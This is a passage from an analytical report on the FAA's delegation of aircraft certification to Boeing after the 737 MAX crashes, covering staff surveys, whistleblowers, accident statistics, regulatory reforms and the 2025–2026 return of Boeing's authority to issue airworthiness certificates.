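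The agreement took effect in January 2016, ten months before the survey. Some respondents may have been describing older incidents, so the survey can't show that the agreement failed. But in November 2018 the FAA began a formal compliance action, unrelated to the Lion Air crash, over undue pressure on ODA members. Boeing asked for three extensions before it replied, and the FAA did not accept the reply. In June 2019 and March 2020, the agency opened further investigations into possible pressure.

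Boeing's later surveys suggest slow improvement after the crashes. In 2019, 44 percent of the ODA engineers surveyed reported undue pressure and 37 percent were concerned about retaliation, according to The Spokesman-Review. Both figures were higher than in 2016, though the crashes may have made engineers more willing to complain. In 2022, 49 percent said interference had eased, 45 percent saw no change and 6 percent thought it had worsened. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* covers a survey by Integrity Lab, a consultancy Boeing hired, in which nearly a quarter of respondents were still concerned about retaliation.

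The FAA began a broad review in 2021 after some Boeing engineers told it they were under pressure, according to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*. Boeing responded that it had told its staff to treat the FAA's delegates with the same respect as the regulator. Congress's 2020 reform act had already banned manufacturers' supervisors from interfering with delegates, and in 2022 the FAA issued a policy to protect company employees who act for it. These rules depend heavily on people reporting what happens to them, which many ARs had said they were afraid to do. An expert panel was still concerned about retaliation in 2024.

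### The FAA's survey of its own staff

From October 2019 to February 2020, the nonprofit research organization MITRE surveyed the FAA's Aviation Safety organization, which includes the Aircraft Certification Service. It invited all 7,147 members to take part, and 1,814 answered. MITRE also held 25 focus groups in six cities and conducted 17 interviews with executives and union leaders. The House committee's staff took these results from a draft of its report:

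| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| My front-line manager supports safety | 71% |
| I am comfortable reporting safety concerns | 69% |
| We lack the people and resources we need for safety | 52% |
| Safety concerns will not be addressed | 49% |
| The FAA does not delegate certification appropriately | 43% (54% in the Aircraft Certification Service) |
| Fear of retribution is one reason employees don't report safety issues | 34% |
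| External pressure gets in the way of safety decisions | 56% (Aircraft Certification Service only) |

The favorable answers make the unfavorable ones more credible. If only embittered employees had replied, they would probably not have rated their immediate managers so highly. Their complaint was about senior leaders, who many thought cared too much about industry's business goals. This also explains how 69 percent could be comfortable reporting a concern when 49 percent expected no action on it.

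In the comments, one employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Another said that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want".

The survey's weakness is that three-quarters of the staff did not answer. The 43 percent of respondents who criticized delegation were about 780 people. Critics would make up 11 percent of the organization if everyone who didn't answer was satisfied, and 86 percent if they all agreed with the critics. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, but the survey doesn't show where. A larger sample would not have helped much if the same kinds of people had answered.

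The survey's timing makes this worse, because two crashes had already put delegation in the news. That gave critics a reason to respond and may have changed other people's minds. The results therefore can't show what FAA staff thought when they were certifying the MAX, or whether trust in senior leaders had fallen since. They do show that hundreds of FAA safety employees were willing to criticize the agency to its own contractor. Hindsight can't fully explain their views, because the unions representing FAA certification staff had made many of the same complaints in February 2017, before the MAX had carried a passenger.

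### When FAA managers overruled their engineers

In one case, FAA staff found a problem with the MAX's rudder cable, and their managers sided with Boeing. The danger that engine fragments could cut an aircraft's controls was well known. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight, and the fragments cut the hydraulic lines that moved the rudder and other control surfaces. The crew could barely steer, and 112 people died in the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa.

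Collins sat on the oversight board that agreed with the specialists' objections to the MAX's cable. The 18 officials whom the agency overruled included four managers and a pilot, so the dispute was not simply between engineers and managers.

The managers answered an objection about safety with a point about procedure, that the FAA had followed its rules. They could have made a better argument, because in 1997 the FAA had accepted the cable on the 737 Next Generation while urging Boeing to improve it. *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a hearing record from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, includes an FAA memo to the safety oversight board dated June 30, 2017. If that memo was the managers' reply, they answered the board more than three months after the FAA had certified the aircraft.

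The other dispute concerned lightning protection on the Boeing 787. More than half of the plane is carbon-fiber composite, which conducts electricity poorly. Boeing had therefore put copper foil on part of the wings to spread the current from a lightning strike and keep it from igniting the fuel inside. In late 2018 Boeing decided the foil was unnecessary. It built about 40 sets of wings without it before seeking the FAA's approval.

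On February 22, 2019, BASOO rejected the change because its experts thought it increased the risk of a fuel tank igniting. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision. In a June memo, an FAA employee objected that managers were also delegating the system safety assessment to Boeing because the agency could not "support the airplane delivery schedule".

One FAA official told the House staff that Boeing was gaming the system. By the time the agency heard about the change, Boeing could argue that scrapping the wings would cost it millions of dollars. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said he had not known about the dispute until the committee raised it that November. He thought Boeing had done nothing wrong, because manufacturers may build whatever they like at their own financial risk, as long as they don't deliver it without approval. Boeing delivered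 none of the altered aircraft before the FAA approved the change.

Bahrami was right about the rules, but his answer doesn't address the pressure on whoever had to decide with 40 sets of wings already finished. It also doesn't explain why the managers thought the foil was unnecessary. The House staff's account gives no technical reason for the reversal, so it is hard to judge who was right about the risk of fire.

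FAA managers are entitled to overrule their specialists, and formal objections of this kind are rare. The House staff also chose cases that supported their argument, so these disputes can't show how often managers were wrong. But like the 787 battery case, they suggest that the problem was managers' decisions more than a shortage of capable engineers.

### Whistleblowers

The best-known whistleblower from Boeing, Ed Pierson, was a senior manager at the factory near Seattle that built the MAX. In June 2018, four months before the Lion Air crash, Pierson emailed the head of the 737 program that exhausted workers and schedule pressure were endangering quality. He later recommended stopping the production line, but Boeing did not slow it until April 2019. Boeing responded that the head of the program had met Pierson, that senior executives had reviewed his concerns, and that Pierson had not identified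 any particular defect. Pierson has said that he knows of no production fault that contributed to either crash. His testimony is therefore evidence about the pressure inside Boeing, but not much about delegation.

Over 20 months, the Senate Commerce Committee heard from 57 whistleblowers, many of them FAA employees. Most accused FAA managers of favoring the companies they regulated. In several cases, the committee's staff found that managers had overruled inspectors on clear violations, and that inspectors who resisted faced investigation or reassignment. The FAA office meant to handle such complaints independently often sent them back to the part of the agency they were about. The committee's chairman was a Republican, while Democratic staff wrote the House report, so party politics alone is unlikely to explain the similar complaints in the two investigations.

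Much of this evidence comes from the oversight of airlines, including Southwest, and not from aircraft certification. But the committee also found that inadequately trained inspectors had served on the FAA board that evaluated the MAX for pilot training.

One whistleblower ran a very small, informal test of Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognize a runaway stabilizer within four seconds. Three crews faced the problem in a simulator for the older 737 Next Generation, which had no MCAS. All three recovered, but they took 7, 9 and 11 seconds to identify the problem and between 49 and 62 seconds to finish correcting it.

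The committee's staff concluded that poor training and coziness with industry could have contributed to the certification of the MAX, but that it was impossible to determine how much. The FAA had not fully answered more than half of the staff's requests for information, and had let them interview only 10 of the 21 employees they asked for.

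## The safety record and other countries' systems

Defenders of delegation can answer the surveys and whistleblowers with accident statistics. US airlines made roughly 90 million flights from 2010 to 2018, and one passenger died in an accident. In its review of 2018, FlightGlobal (2019) attributes that death to an engine failure on a Southwest Airlines 737-700. The House Subcommittee on Aviation's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), a briefing for a hearing on the crashes, cites an FAA estimate that the risk of a fatal airline accident in the United States had fallen by 95 percent since 1997.

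### The case for delegation

Manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work on the aircraft behind this record. If they had been approving dangerous designs, we would expect some of those designs to have caused crashes, and few did. Even in GAO's older figures, pilot error caused far more airliner losses than aircraft failures did. Critics of the FAA don't dispute the record. The Department of Transportation OIG called it excellent in the summary of its critical 2021 audit.

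Reviewers had also examined delegation for decades without recommending that the FAA end it. In 1973 Representative Jack Brooks complained in Congress that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves". The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board replied that the problems the board had seen generally came from how the FAA carried out delegation, not from the idea itself. The National Academies committee took much the same view in 1980, as did later government auditors.

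After the crashes, the Special Committee recommended that the FAA keep its delegation system and warned that radical changes could jeopardize the safety achieved in recent decades. It rejected the term "self-certification" because designees are legally distinct from their employers when they act for the FAA. It argued that delegation put more experts to work on each aircraft, and that the FAA would delay new designs, including safer ones, if it did everything itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also accepted delegation, but only if the FAA stayed adequately engaged.

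The Special Committee's endorsement is weaker than it looks because its five members had instructions not to find fault and did not evaluate the aircraft's technical design. They also cited the safety statistics as evidence that the certification system was effective, so their endorsement partly repeats the argument from the safety record. They found that the FAA had chosen its level of involvement in the MAX appropriately, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review could not work out how the agency had chosen it.

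### What a clean record can prove

If an aircraft has made *n* flights without a fatal crash, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its rate of fatal crashes per flight is below about 3/*n*. They call this the rule of three. It assumes that each flight has the same small probability *p* of a fatal crash, so the probability of completing all *n* flights safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3, so if *p* were higher than about 3/*n*, a clean record of that length would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening.

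Shortly after the second crash, the aviation news site AirInsight (2019) tried to reassure nervous flyers by pointing out that the MAX had made 19,017 US flights without incident from January to November 2018. By the rule of three, that record shows only that the crash rate was probably below 158 per million flights. The Special Committee likewise noted that US flight data contained no cases of runaway trim on the MAX, but the plane had made too few US flights for this to be strong evidence of safety.

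Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2021) gives the MAX's actual rate as 7.12 fatal losses per million departures through 2020. That is about 80 times the rate of its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation, which was 0.09. With two crashes, the MAX's rate implies about 281,000 flights, nearly all before March 2019, because the fleet was then grounded until late 2020. Even at the MAX's rate, there was an 87 percent chance of completing those 19,017 US flights without a fatal crash.

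Two crashes are too few for a precise rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 26 crashes per million flights, but even the bottom of that range is nearly ten times the Next Generation's rate. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* reports a lower estimate, from industry officials using unofficial data, of about two per million. That is still about 22 times the Next Generation's rate.

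The redesigned MAX has had no fatal crash. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) puts the MAX's lifetime fatal crash rate at 0.27 per million flights, down from earlier years, which implies about 7 million flights since it returned to service. By the rule of three, the redesigned aircraft's rate is below about 0.4 per million. That is much better than before the redesign, but not yet enough to show that the MAX is as safe as the Next Generation, whose rate is now 0.08.

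Flight records are even less useful for judging individual systems. Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Confirming this from flight records would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. All the jet airliners in Boeing's statistics have flown 1.97 billion hours since 1959. Regulators therefore have to rely on engineering analysis for such systems, and the FAA delegates much of the checking of that analysis.

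### Aircraft from before the ODA

The US airline record covers enough flights to show that flying was very safe. With one fatal passenger accident in 90 million flights, the rate was probably below 0.05 per million. But most of the aircraft flying from 2010 to 2018 were older designs. The FAA certified the 737-700 in 1997, the 737-800 in 1998 and the last of the Next Generation models in 2007, two years before Boeing switched to an ODA. European authorities certified the Airbus A320 in 1988.

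The record is therefore good evidence that a system with extensive delegation can produce safe aircraft, at least when the FAA appoints the designees, but it is weak evidence about the ODA. Draft FAA slides (2023), based on interviews with manufacturers, put Boeing's delegation level at 39 percent before the ODA and 82 percent after. Cessna's fell from 68 to 55 percent, and Rockwell Collins's stayed at 99. Boeing's percentages were averages or counts by project, so they aren't comparable with GAO's figure of 95 percent for the 747-400. But if they are roughly right, the ODA changed delegation more at Boeing than at some other manufacturers, and Boeing's older aircraft are a poor guide to how the ODA worked.

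Between 2009 and the first MAX crash, the FAA certified three new or heavily revised families of Boeing passenger aircraft: the 747-8, the 787 and the 737 MAX. It later grounded the 787 and the MAX. Three families are a small sample, and Boeing had started the 787 years before it had an ODA. Nobody died in the battery failures that grounded the 787. Boeing's 2026 statistics list no losses of that aircraft, but they leave out the 2025 crash of Air India Flight 171 because the accident was still categorized as "unknown or undetermined".

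It is also unclear how much of the improvement in safety came from certification. The Special Committee reported that deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in 2019, and credited technology, training, procedures and oversight together. That comparison starts from an unusually bad year, which included the crashes of TWA Flight 800 and ValuJet Flight 592. Worldwide, the risk of dying on a flight fell from about 1 in 750,000 boardings in 1978–1987 to 1 in 2.7 million in 1998–2007. Most of that decline came before the ODA existed, and it took place across many countries with other systems.

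The record can also worsen for reasons unrelated to delegation. In January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. That November, a UPS MD-11 lost an engine on takeoff from Louisville, and 14 people died. The collision has no obvious connection to delegation, and the MD-11 was 34 years old.

### The FAA's risk estimate after the first crash

The FAA learned that the MAX was dangerous without having to wait for a longer safety record. On November 5, 2018, a week after the Lion Air crash, the FAA concluded from a preliminary assessment that it needed to act urgently. Two days later it issued an emergency directive telling pilots to follow a revised procedure if the stabilizer moved on its own. The agency then made a fuller risk estimate, dated December 3, using its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM).

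A TARAM analysis estimates how often a failure will occur over the life of a fleet, how likely each failure is to cause a crash, and how many people a crash will kill. For the MAX, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA assumed:

- a fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a lifetime of about 30 years
- that 1 in 100 pilots would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated by mistake
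- that a crash would kill everyone on board, plus 5 people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft

The result was a projected 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The Columbian reports that a result above 0.02 requires the FAA to issue at least a directive to airlines. The agency had already issued one, and it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which it expected by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft before the second crash.

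The House staff called this a gamble and pointed out that the estimate meant about one crash every two years. But that average assumes a fleet of 4,800, and in March 2019 there were 387 aircraft. If each of the 4,800 flew for 30 years, the estimate implies one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying from December to July would accumulate some 230 aircraft-years, which gives a 2.5 percent chance of a crash before the fix. On its own assumptions, the FAA was accepting that risk. This is easier to understand than a decision to accept 15 crashes, but the risk was still high for a known defect.

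The estimate depended most on the assumption about pilots. If 1 in 10 pilots failed to respond properly, it would rise to 154 crashes, and the chance of a crash before July would rise to over 20 percent. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that for another TARAM analysis he asked several FAA pilots for such a number, got hugely varying answers and settled on 1 in 100. Of the two crews known to have faced the fault on the MAX, one had crashed and the other had needed a third pilot's help. Two crews are too few to establish a rate, but their experience gave the FAA little reason to expect 99 percent of crews to respond properly.

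The second crash came far sooner than the estimate implied. Even if all 387 aircraft had been flying since the MAX entered service in May 2017, they would have accumulated only about 710 aircraft-years before that crash.

Congress later ordered an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). FAA managers declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the reviewers. The panel recommended that the agency account for uncertainty in its inputs, collect data on how crews actually perform, and have outsiders review its analyses of serious incidents. It also found that the FAA had only one recognized expert in the methodology and no formal training program for it.

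It is also unclear who used the result. Bahrami, the FAA's safety chief, told the House staff that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis. In February 2019, he and other FAA officials told two House leaders that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". The FAA did not tell the committee which senior officials had known of the estimate.

The FAA did this analysis itself, so delegation can't explain the analysis's weaknesses. They support a broader version of the third claim, that the agency lost the ability to check, because they show that it was short of expertise even for work it had kept. Taking certification tasks back from Boeing would not have been enough without people who could do them well.

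### How Europe and Brazil approve designs

The Special Committee counted Europe among the places that use a form of delegation. *Analysis of the Organization Designation Authorization in Aircraft Certification* (Winkeler, de Andrade and de Oliveira, 2022) disputes this on the grounds that European manufacturers' employees do not act for the government. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves the company as a competent design organization, and the company then takes responsibility for its own findings.

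To get this approval, a company gives EASA a handbook describing its structure, procedures and senior staff. It must also have a design assurance system, which covers how it develops a design, demonstrates that the design complies with the rules, and independently checks the demonstration. In the earlier example of the hydraulic-line bracket, one engineer would write the report, another would verify it, and the company would declare that the bracket complied. EASA could accept the declaration or investigate it.

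| | United States (Boeing's ODA on the MAX) | Europe | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the company's checkers act for | The FAA | The company | The company |
| Who appoints them | Boeing, subject to FAA review | The company, under procedures that EASA has approved | The company, under a similar system |
| What the authority keeps | Type certificates and retained items | Type certificates, major design changes and the right to investigate any finding | Type certificates and oversight of the company |
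| Whether a manufacturer needs the organizational approval to get a type certificate | No | Yes | No |

Brazil's civil aviation agency, ANAC, largely follows the European model. But it also lets an applicant without an approved design organization seek a type certificate by demonstrating compliance, and it had not adopted all the privileges that Europe gives approved companies.

European companies can approve minor changes and many repairs themselves. For larger projects, EASA decides how closely to look at each item. Its current rules require it to consider how novel, complex and critical the item is, and how well the company has performed.

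Winkeler and colleagues see two main advantages in the European system. The company has to verify all of its compliance data, whereas an ODA verifies only the part the FAA assigns to it. And the company can't treat a finding as the government's responsibility. EASA also gives companies 21 working days to correct a serious violation that could affect safety, and initially up to three months to correct others.

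This comparison is based mostly on regulations, and the FAA's rules also seemed sound as written. A European engineer who verifies a colleague's work is employed by the manufacturer, as a Boeing AR is, and may face similar deadline pressure. If EASA accepts a declaration without checking it, nobody outside the company has examined the design. The European model makes it clearer who is responsible, but it can require just as much trust in the manufacturer. In 2003, Congress had asked the FAA to develop a similar system, and the Special Committee again encouraged the agency to consider it.

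Accident rates don't show which certification system is better. Through 2020, the A320 and the 737 Next Generation had the same rate of fatal losses, 0.09 per million departures. The MAX has a rate of 0.27, compared with 0.04 for the A320neo, the re-engined Airbus that Boeing designed it to compete with. But the A320 had more room under its wings for large engines, so Airbus did not face the problem that led Boeing to add MCAS.

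### Europe's approval of the MAX

EASA approved the MAX in 2017 by validating the FAA's certificate under an agreement that lets each authority rely on much of the other's work. It did not put the MAX through its own certification process, so its approval is weak evidence that a regulator with a different system would have missed the flaw as well.

EASA also relied on some of the same evidence as the FAA. According to Gates, Miletich and colleagues, Boeing engineers acting for the FAA developed the safety analysis of MCAS that regulators in Europe, Canada and elsewhere then received. If that analysis misled the FAA, it could mislead them too, so the regulators' approvals were not independent checks.

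Europe's approval still counts against the idea that any regulator outside Boeing's influence would have caught the problem, though how strongly depends on how closely EASA's engineers read the analysis, which isn't known. EASA was harder to satisfy when it examined the MAX for itself after the crashes, but by then it knew from the two crashes what to look for. AirInsight's *EASA Unhappy with Boeing Responses* (2019) describes an EASA presentation from September 2019, six months after the grounding, which listed the reliability of the angle-of-attack readings as an issue that Boeing had still not properly addressed.

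## Boeing's authority withdrawn and returned, 2019 to 2026

In late 2019, with the 737 MAX still grounded, the FAA took back one of the tasks it had delegated to Boeing, telling the company that FAA inspectors would issue the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. Boeing regained both powers in full in July 2026, so the years between allow a rough before-and-after test of the effects of a regulator taking work back.

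The test is rough because the FAA took back a task that had little to do with the crashes. MCAS was part of the approved design, so a MAX with the original, dangerous version could pass the check for an airworthiness certificate. Boeing's ODA still made most of the findings on designs, where the FAA had missed the problem. Broderick's *Boeing's Delegation Renewals Come With Homework From FAA* lists type certification among the ODA's five functions and describes one of the FAA's extensions of the ODA's authority as "short-leash".

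The FAA set broad conditions for returning Boeing's authority to issue the certificates. O'Connor reports in *FAA Takes Over All New MAX Airworthiness Certifications* that Boeing needed working systems for quality control and delivery, and that its "compliance, design, and production processes" had to meet all regulatory standards. The agency did not say how it would measure whether Boeing had met these conditions.

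### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress dealt with design approval in the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which became law in December 2020. Many of its provisions match particular failures on the MAX.

| What happened on the MAX | What the act requires |
|---|---|
| Boeing presented MCAS as a minor change and did not submit a revised hazard assessment | Manufacturers must give the FAA the details, failure modes and safety assessment of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, and must report later changes |
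| The FAA delegated the safety documents for MCAS before it understood the redesign | The FAA must validate assumptions about human behavior before it delegates findings on a critical design feature |
| The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual | Manuals must describe such systems and explain what to do if they fail |
| Boeing chose its ARs, subject to FAA review | The FAA must approve each new member of a design company's ODA unit |
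| ARs reached FAA experts through Boeing's managers | Neither the company nor the FAA may stop unit members from contacting FAA staff |
| FAA managers overruled specialists on the rudder cable and lightning protection | FAA staff involved in a dispute can appeal, and the head of aviation safety must give written reasons for the decision |

The limit on delegation would have applied to MCAS, because it covers any feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, and Boeing had rated an MCAS failure as hazardous. Before it delegated the safety assessment, the FAA would have had to examine the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. It might still have accepted the assumption, which came from its own guidance. But the act also required new rules on safety assessments for significant design changes. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial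 Aircraft Certification* (2021) explains that these assessments must consider realistic pilot response times.

This limit is weaker than a ban because the FAA can delegate the rest of the work on a critical feature once it has validated the assumptions, and it can skip the validation if it decides that a task is routine. A shortage of engineers would give the FAA a reason to classify many tasks as routine.

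The act's rule on appointments breaks more clearly with the past. In 2005 the FAA had expected to let experienced companies choose unit members without review, which the act forbids. Since January 2022 the FAA has had 30 days to accept or reject each person a company proposes, and it can withdraw its approval at any time and for any reason. This restores some of the threat that former DERs remembered. It also gives the FAA a lot of personnel work, for which Congress authorized $3 million a year. A later law extended that funding through 2028, according to the government's GovInfo site.

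The act's protection from pressure is less complete. It makes it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA. Interference covers "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as threats and harassment, and assigning other duties that conflict with the delegated work. The rule on conflicting duties could help with the heavy workloads and dual roles that Boeing's ARs complained about in 2016. But a manager who politely asks every morning when a report will be ready is probably not breaking the law. Unit members must report interference to an office inside the company, which investigates and then informs the FAA, though a frightened employee may prefer the right to call the FAA directly.

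Congress also repealed the parts of the 2018 act that told the FAA to streamline certification and make full use of its power to delegate. According to the notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile, it also removed the FAA's duty to "delegate fully" to an ODA holder the functions in the holder's procedures manual.

The act took years to put into practice. Congress left it to the FAA to impose the disclosure duty on manufacturers, and the agency published its proposed rule, *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), more than three years after the act. The new ODA rulebook came out in October 2025.

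### The door plug

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the plug were missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory. The approved design included the bolts, so this was a production fault unrelated to how the FAA had certified the MAX.

The FAA responded by limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. In September 2025 it sought $3.1 million in fines for the blowout and other alleged violations, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*.

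Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) says the accident also led the FAA to revoke Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates. But the FAA's own dates show that it had already withdrawn that power, in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. Boeing delivered the Alaska Airlines aircraft in October 2023, when FAA inspectors were issuing the certificate for every new MAX, so the FAA issued this aircraft's certificate while the bolts were missing.

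This is evidence against the view that moving a check from the company to the government is enough to make it work. It isn't strong evidence that the inspectors were careless, because the cabin lining hides the plug's bolts by the time an aircraft is finished. To catch the fault, someone had to see it while the mechanics were working on that part of the fuselage, or notice that the paperwork for the job was missing. The final certificate is therefore a weak protection against faults of this kind, whether the company or the government signs it.

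### The expert panel

Congress had meanwhile ordered a review of the ODAs held by makers of large airliners. The 24-member review panel included outside experts and people from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and other companies with ODAs. They could inspect unredacted records and interview employees. The act required at least 10 members to endorse a finding and 18 to endorse a recommendation, so a few members could not determine the panel's conclusions on their own.

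The FAA was supposed to convene the panel within 30 days of the act, and the panel had 270 days from its first meeting to report. On that schedule it could have finished by the end of 2021. It reported in February 2024, seven weeks after the door plug accident.

The panel found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company over safety culture. It thought Boeing's reorganization of its ODA had reduced the opportunities to interfere with unit members or retaliate against them. But Boeing could still punish unit members through decisions about pay and furloughs. They were still Boeing employees after the 2020 act, and the FAA's role in approving their appointments did not extend to their pay.

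The FAA could have limited, suspended or ended Boeing's ODA in response to the panel's findings. In May 2025 it renewed the ODA for three years.

### Alternating weeks

In September 2025 the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. From September 29, Boeing's ODA and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks. Nothing else in the history of the MAX comes as close to a controlled comparison between a manufacturer's staff and the regulator's.

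The alternating weeks were a sensible design because both groups inspected aircraft from the same factories over the same months, so better training at the factory or a faster production line would affect both about equally. If the FAA had simply handed the work back and compared 2026 with 2025, any difference might have come from such changes. A random order of weeks would have been slightly better, because nobody could then have planned around the schedule.

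In July 2026 the FAA (2026) reported that over the past eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in Boeing's weeks and its own. In the announcement, the agency gave no figures, not even the number of aircraft or defects, and it didn't define a finding or say how large a difference it would have accepted. It also didn't explain why the comparison covered eight months when the arrangement had run for more than nine.

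How to interpret the result depends on what the inspectors counted. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that Boeing and the FAA made similar findings when they issued certificates. If each side recorded the defects it noticed, the comparison tests whether Boeing's inspectors were as strict as the FAA's, because a lenient inspector would record fewer defects on aircraft of the same quality. Similar totals would then be evidence against leniency, at least for common defects.

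Similar totals can't show that either side caught every fault, because both could have missed the same kind. The FAA could have tested for this by having a second team reinspect some of the aircraft without seeing the first team's results.

A trial this size is also too small to reliably detect rare, serious faults. The production limit on the MAX never went above 47 a month in this period, so eight months of production would be at most 376 aircraft, or 188 for each side. Even if Boeing's inspectors let no dangerous fault through in 188 aircraft, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 60, by the rule of three. The door plug fault was presumably much rarer, so the trial would probably have missed it even if Boeing's inspectors were several times worse than the FAA's at catching such faults.

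Boeing's inspectors also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own staff and that the company's authority depended on the outcome, so they had every reason to be careful. The trial can't show how they will behave once the comparison has ended and an airline is waiting for a late delivery.

None of this bears on the approval of a new design. An inspector at the end of the production line compares the aircraft with its drawings, while an engineer judging a new flight control system has to decide whether the design in the drawings is safe, often from untested assumptions. The finding on a given system is also made only once, so Boeing and the FAA can't take turns making it. The FAA could get closer to a fair test by having its engineers redo a random sample of delegated findings without seeing the unit members' conclusions. That would take many engineers who understand the systems as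 well as Boeing's did.

### The decision of July 2026

Boeing regained the authority to issue certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on July 20, 2026. The FAA said it would continue inspections and audits, and watch Boeing's safety culture and its safety management system, the formal process the 2020 act requires for finding and reducing risks. The FAA had also raised the limit on MAX production in stages, from 38 a month to 47.

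The FAA's best argument for the decision was that its inspectors could now concentrate on finding potential defects earlier in manufacturing, as its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said. The agency had been more specific when it announced the trial in 2025, promising more inspectors at critical stages of assembly. This makes sense after the door plug accident, because an inspector who watches a mechanic close up a fuselage can see bolts that are hidden in the finished aircraft.

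But the FAA made much the same promise when it created the ODA, and ten years later auditors found that many FAA staff were behind on their inspections. The promise is easier to check this time, because the FAA could publish how many hours its inspectors spend on the factory floor and what they find.

Critics had already questioned in 2025 how far Boeing had reformed. With the full return of its authority, Boeing regained the power to declare that an aircraft matches its approved design, but the FAA still issues the certificate for the design. The headline on the car and transport site Jalopnik, *FAA Says Boeing Can Decide Whether Or Not Its Planes Are Safe* (Werner, 2026), therefore overstates the change. A better objection is that the FAA asked the public to trust a comparison without publishing the data. If the results were as good as the agency said, it could have published a table of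 findings per aircraft with little harm to itself.

### Has the FAA rebuilt its capacity?

In 2020, Congress acted on the third claim, that the FAA had lost the ability to check manufacturers' work. It authorized $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep engineers, inspectors, software experts and other specialists, and another $10 million a year for training. It also ordered a review of whether the agency had the expertise to oversee new technology.

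The $27 million was about 11 percent of the Aircraft Certification Service's annual budget in 2019. At that year's average cost per employee, it would have paid for about 150 people. That could have made a noticeable difference in an organization of 1,350, particularly if many had gone to the Seattle office, where about 24 engineers oversaw Boeing. But an authorization only permits Congress to provide the money later, and the FAA had struggled to hire specialists even when it had funds.

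The FAA's 2025 and 2026 announcements about Boeing describe where inspectors will spend their time but do not give the number of inspectors or of engineers available to review designs. An increase in staff would not necessarily strengthen oversight, because managers could again assign the additional people to other work. In 2022 the National Academies reported a shortage of experts in the FAA's risk method, which suggests that the agency was still understaffed in at least one important specialty more than a year after the act.

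Recent certifications have been slower. The FAA approved the smaller 737-7 in August 2026, about eight years after the program began in 2018 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7*). The 737 MAX 8 took about five years.

The 737-10, the largest MAX, followed on October 20, 2026. Boeing had introduced it in 2017 and in 2020 still expected to deliver the first one in 2023, as OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports. Boeing now expects to start deliveries in 2027.

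These delays could mean that the FAA has become a tougher regulator, but they could equally come from a shortage of engineers at the agency. The grounding of the MAX also took up 20 months, and Boeing had technical problems of its own to solve. In May 2026 Bedford said that the 737-7 would come first, then the 737-10, and that the 777X, a new version of Boeing's large long-range airliner, would have to wait until after 2026. Aeronautics Magazine's *Boeing 777X Certification Delayed Again as FAA Clears Path for 737 MAX* (2026) describes this as a queue, which might mean that the FAA could not handle all three at once, or just that Boeing finished its work on them at different times.

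The amount of testing shows how much evidence there was, but not how closely the FAA checked it. Boeing (2026) says the 737-10 program included nearly 1,000 test flights, but FAA test pilots who knew about the more powerful MCAS also flew on the 737 MAX 8. It would be more useful to know how many of the 737-10's safety assessments FAA engineers reviewed themselves, and how often they made Boeing change something.

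The 737-10 itself provides a little more evidence. It has an improved angle-of-attack system. Its certification also started deadlines for safety upgrades to other MAX aircraft registered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026). These are real improvements, but everyone involved knew by then which sensor had failed. Fixing a known weakness takes much less skill than finding an unknown one in a new design, as the FAA failed to do in 2016.

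## Experiments and theories on why oversight weakens

Boeing paid the authorized representatives (ARs) who approved much of the 737 MAX. We can't tell from this case how much that mattered, because nobody can rerun the certification with someone else paying the ARs. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives a better idea of what such payment can do, because the researchers changed who paid the auditors and measured the effect on their reports.

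### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

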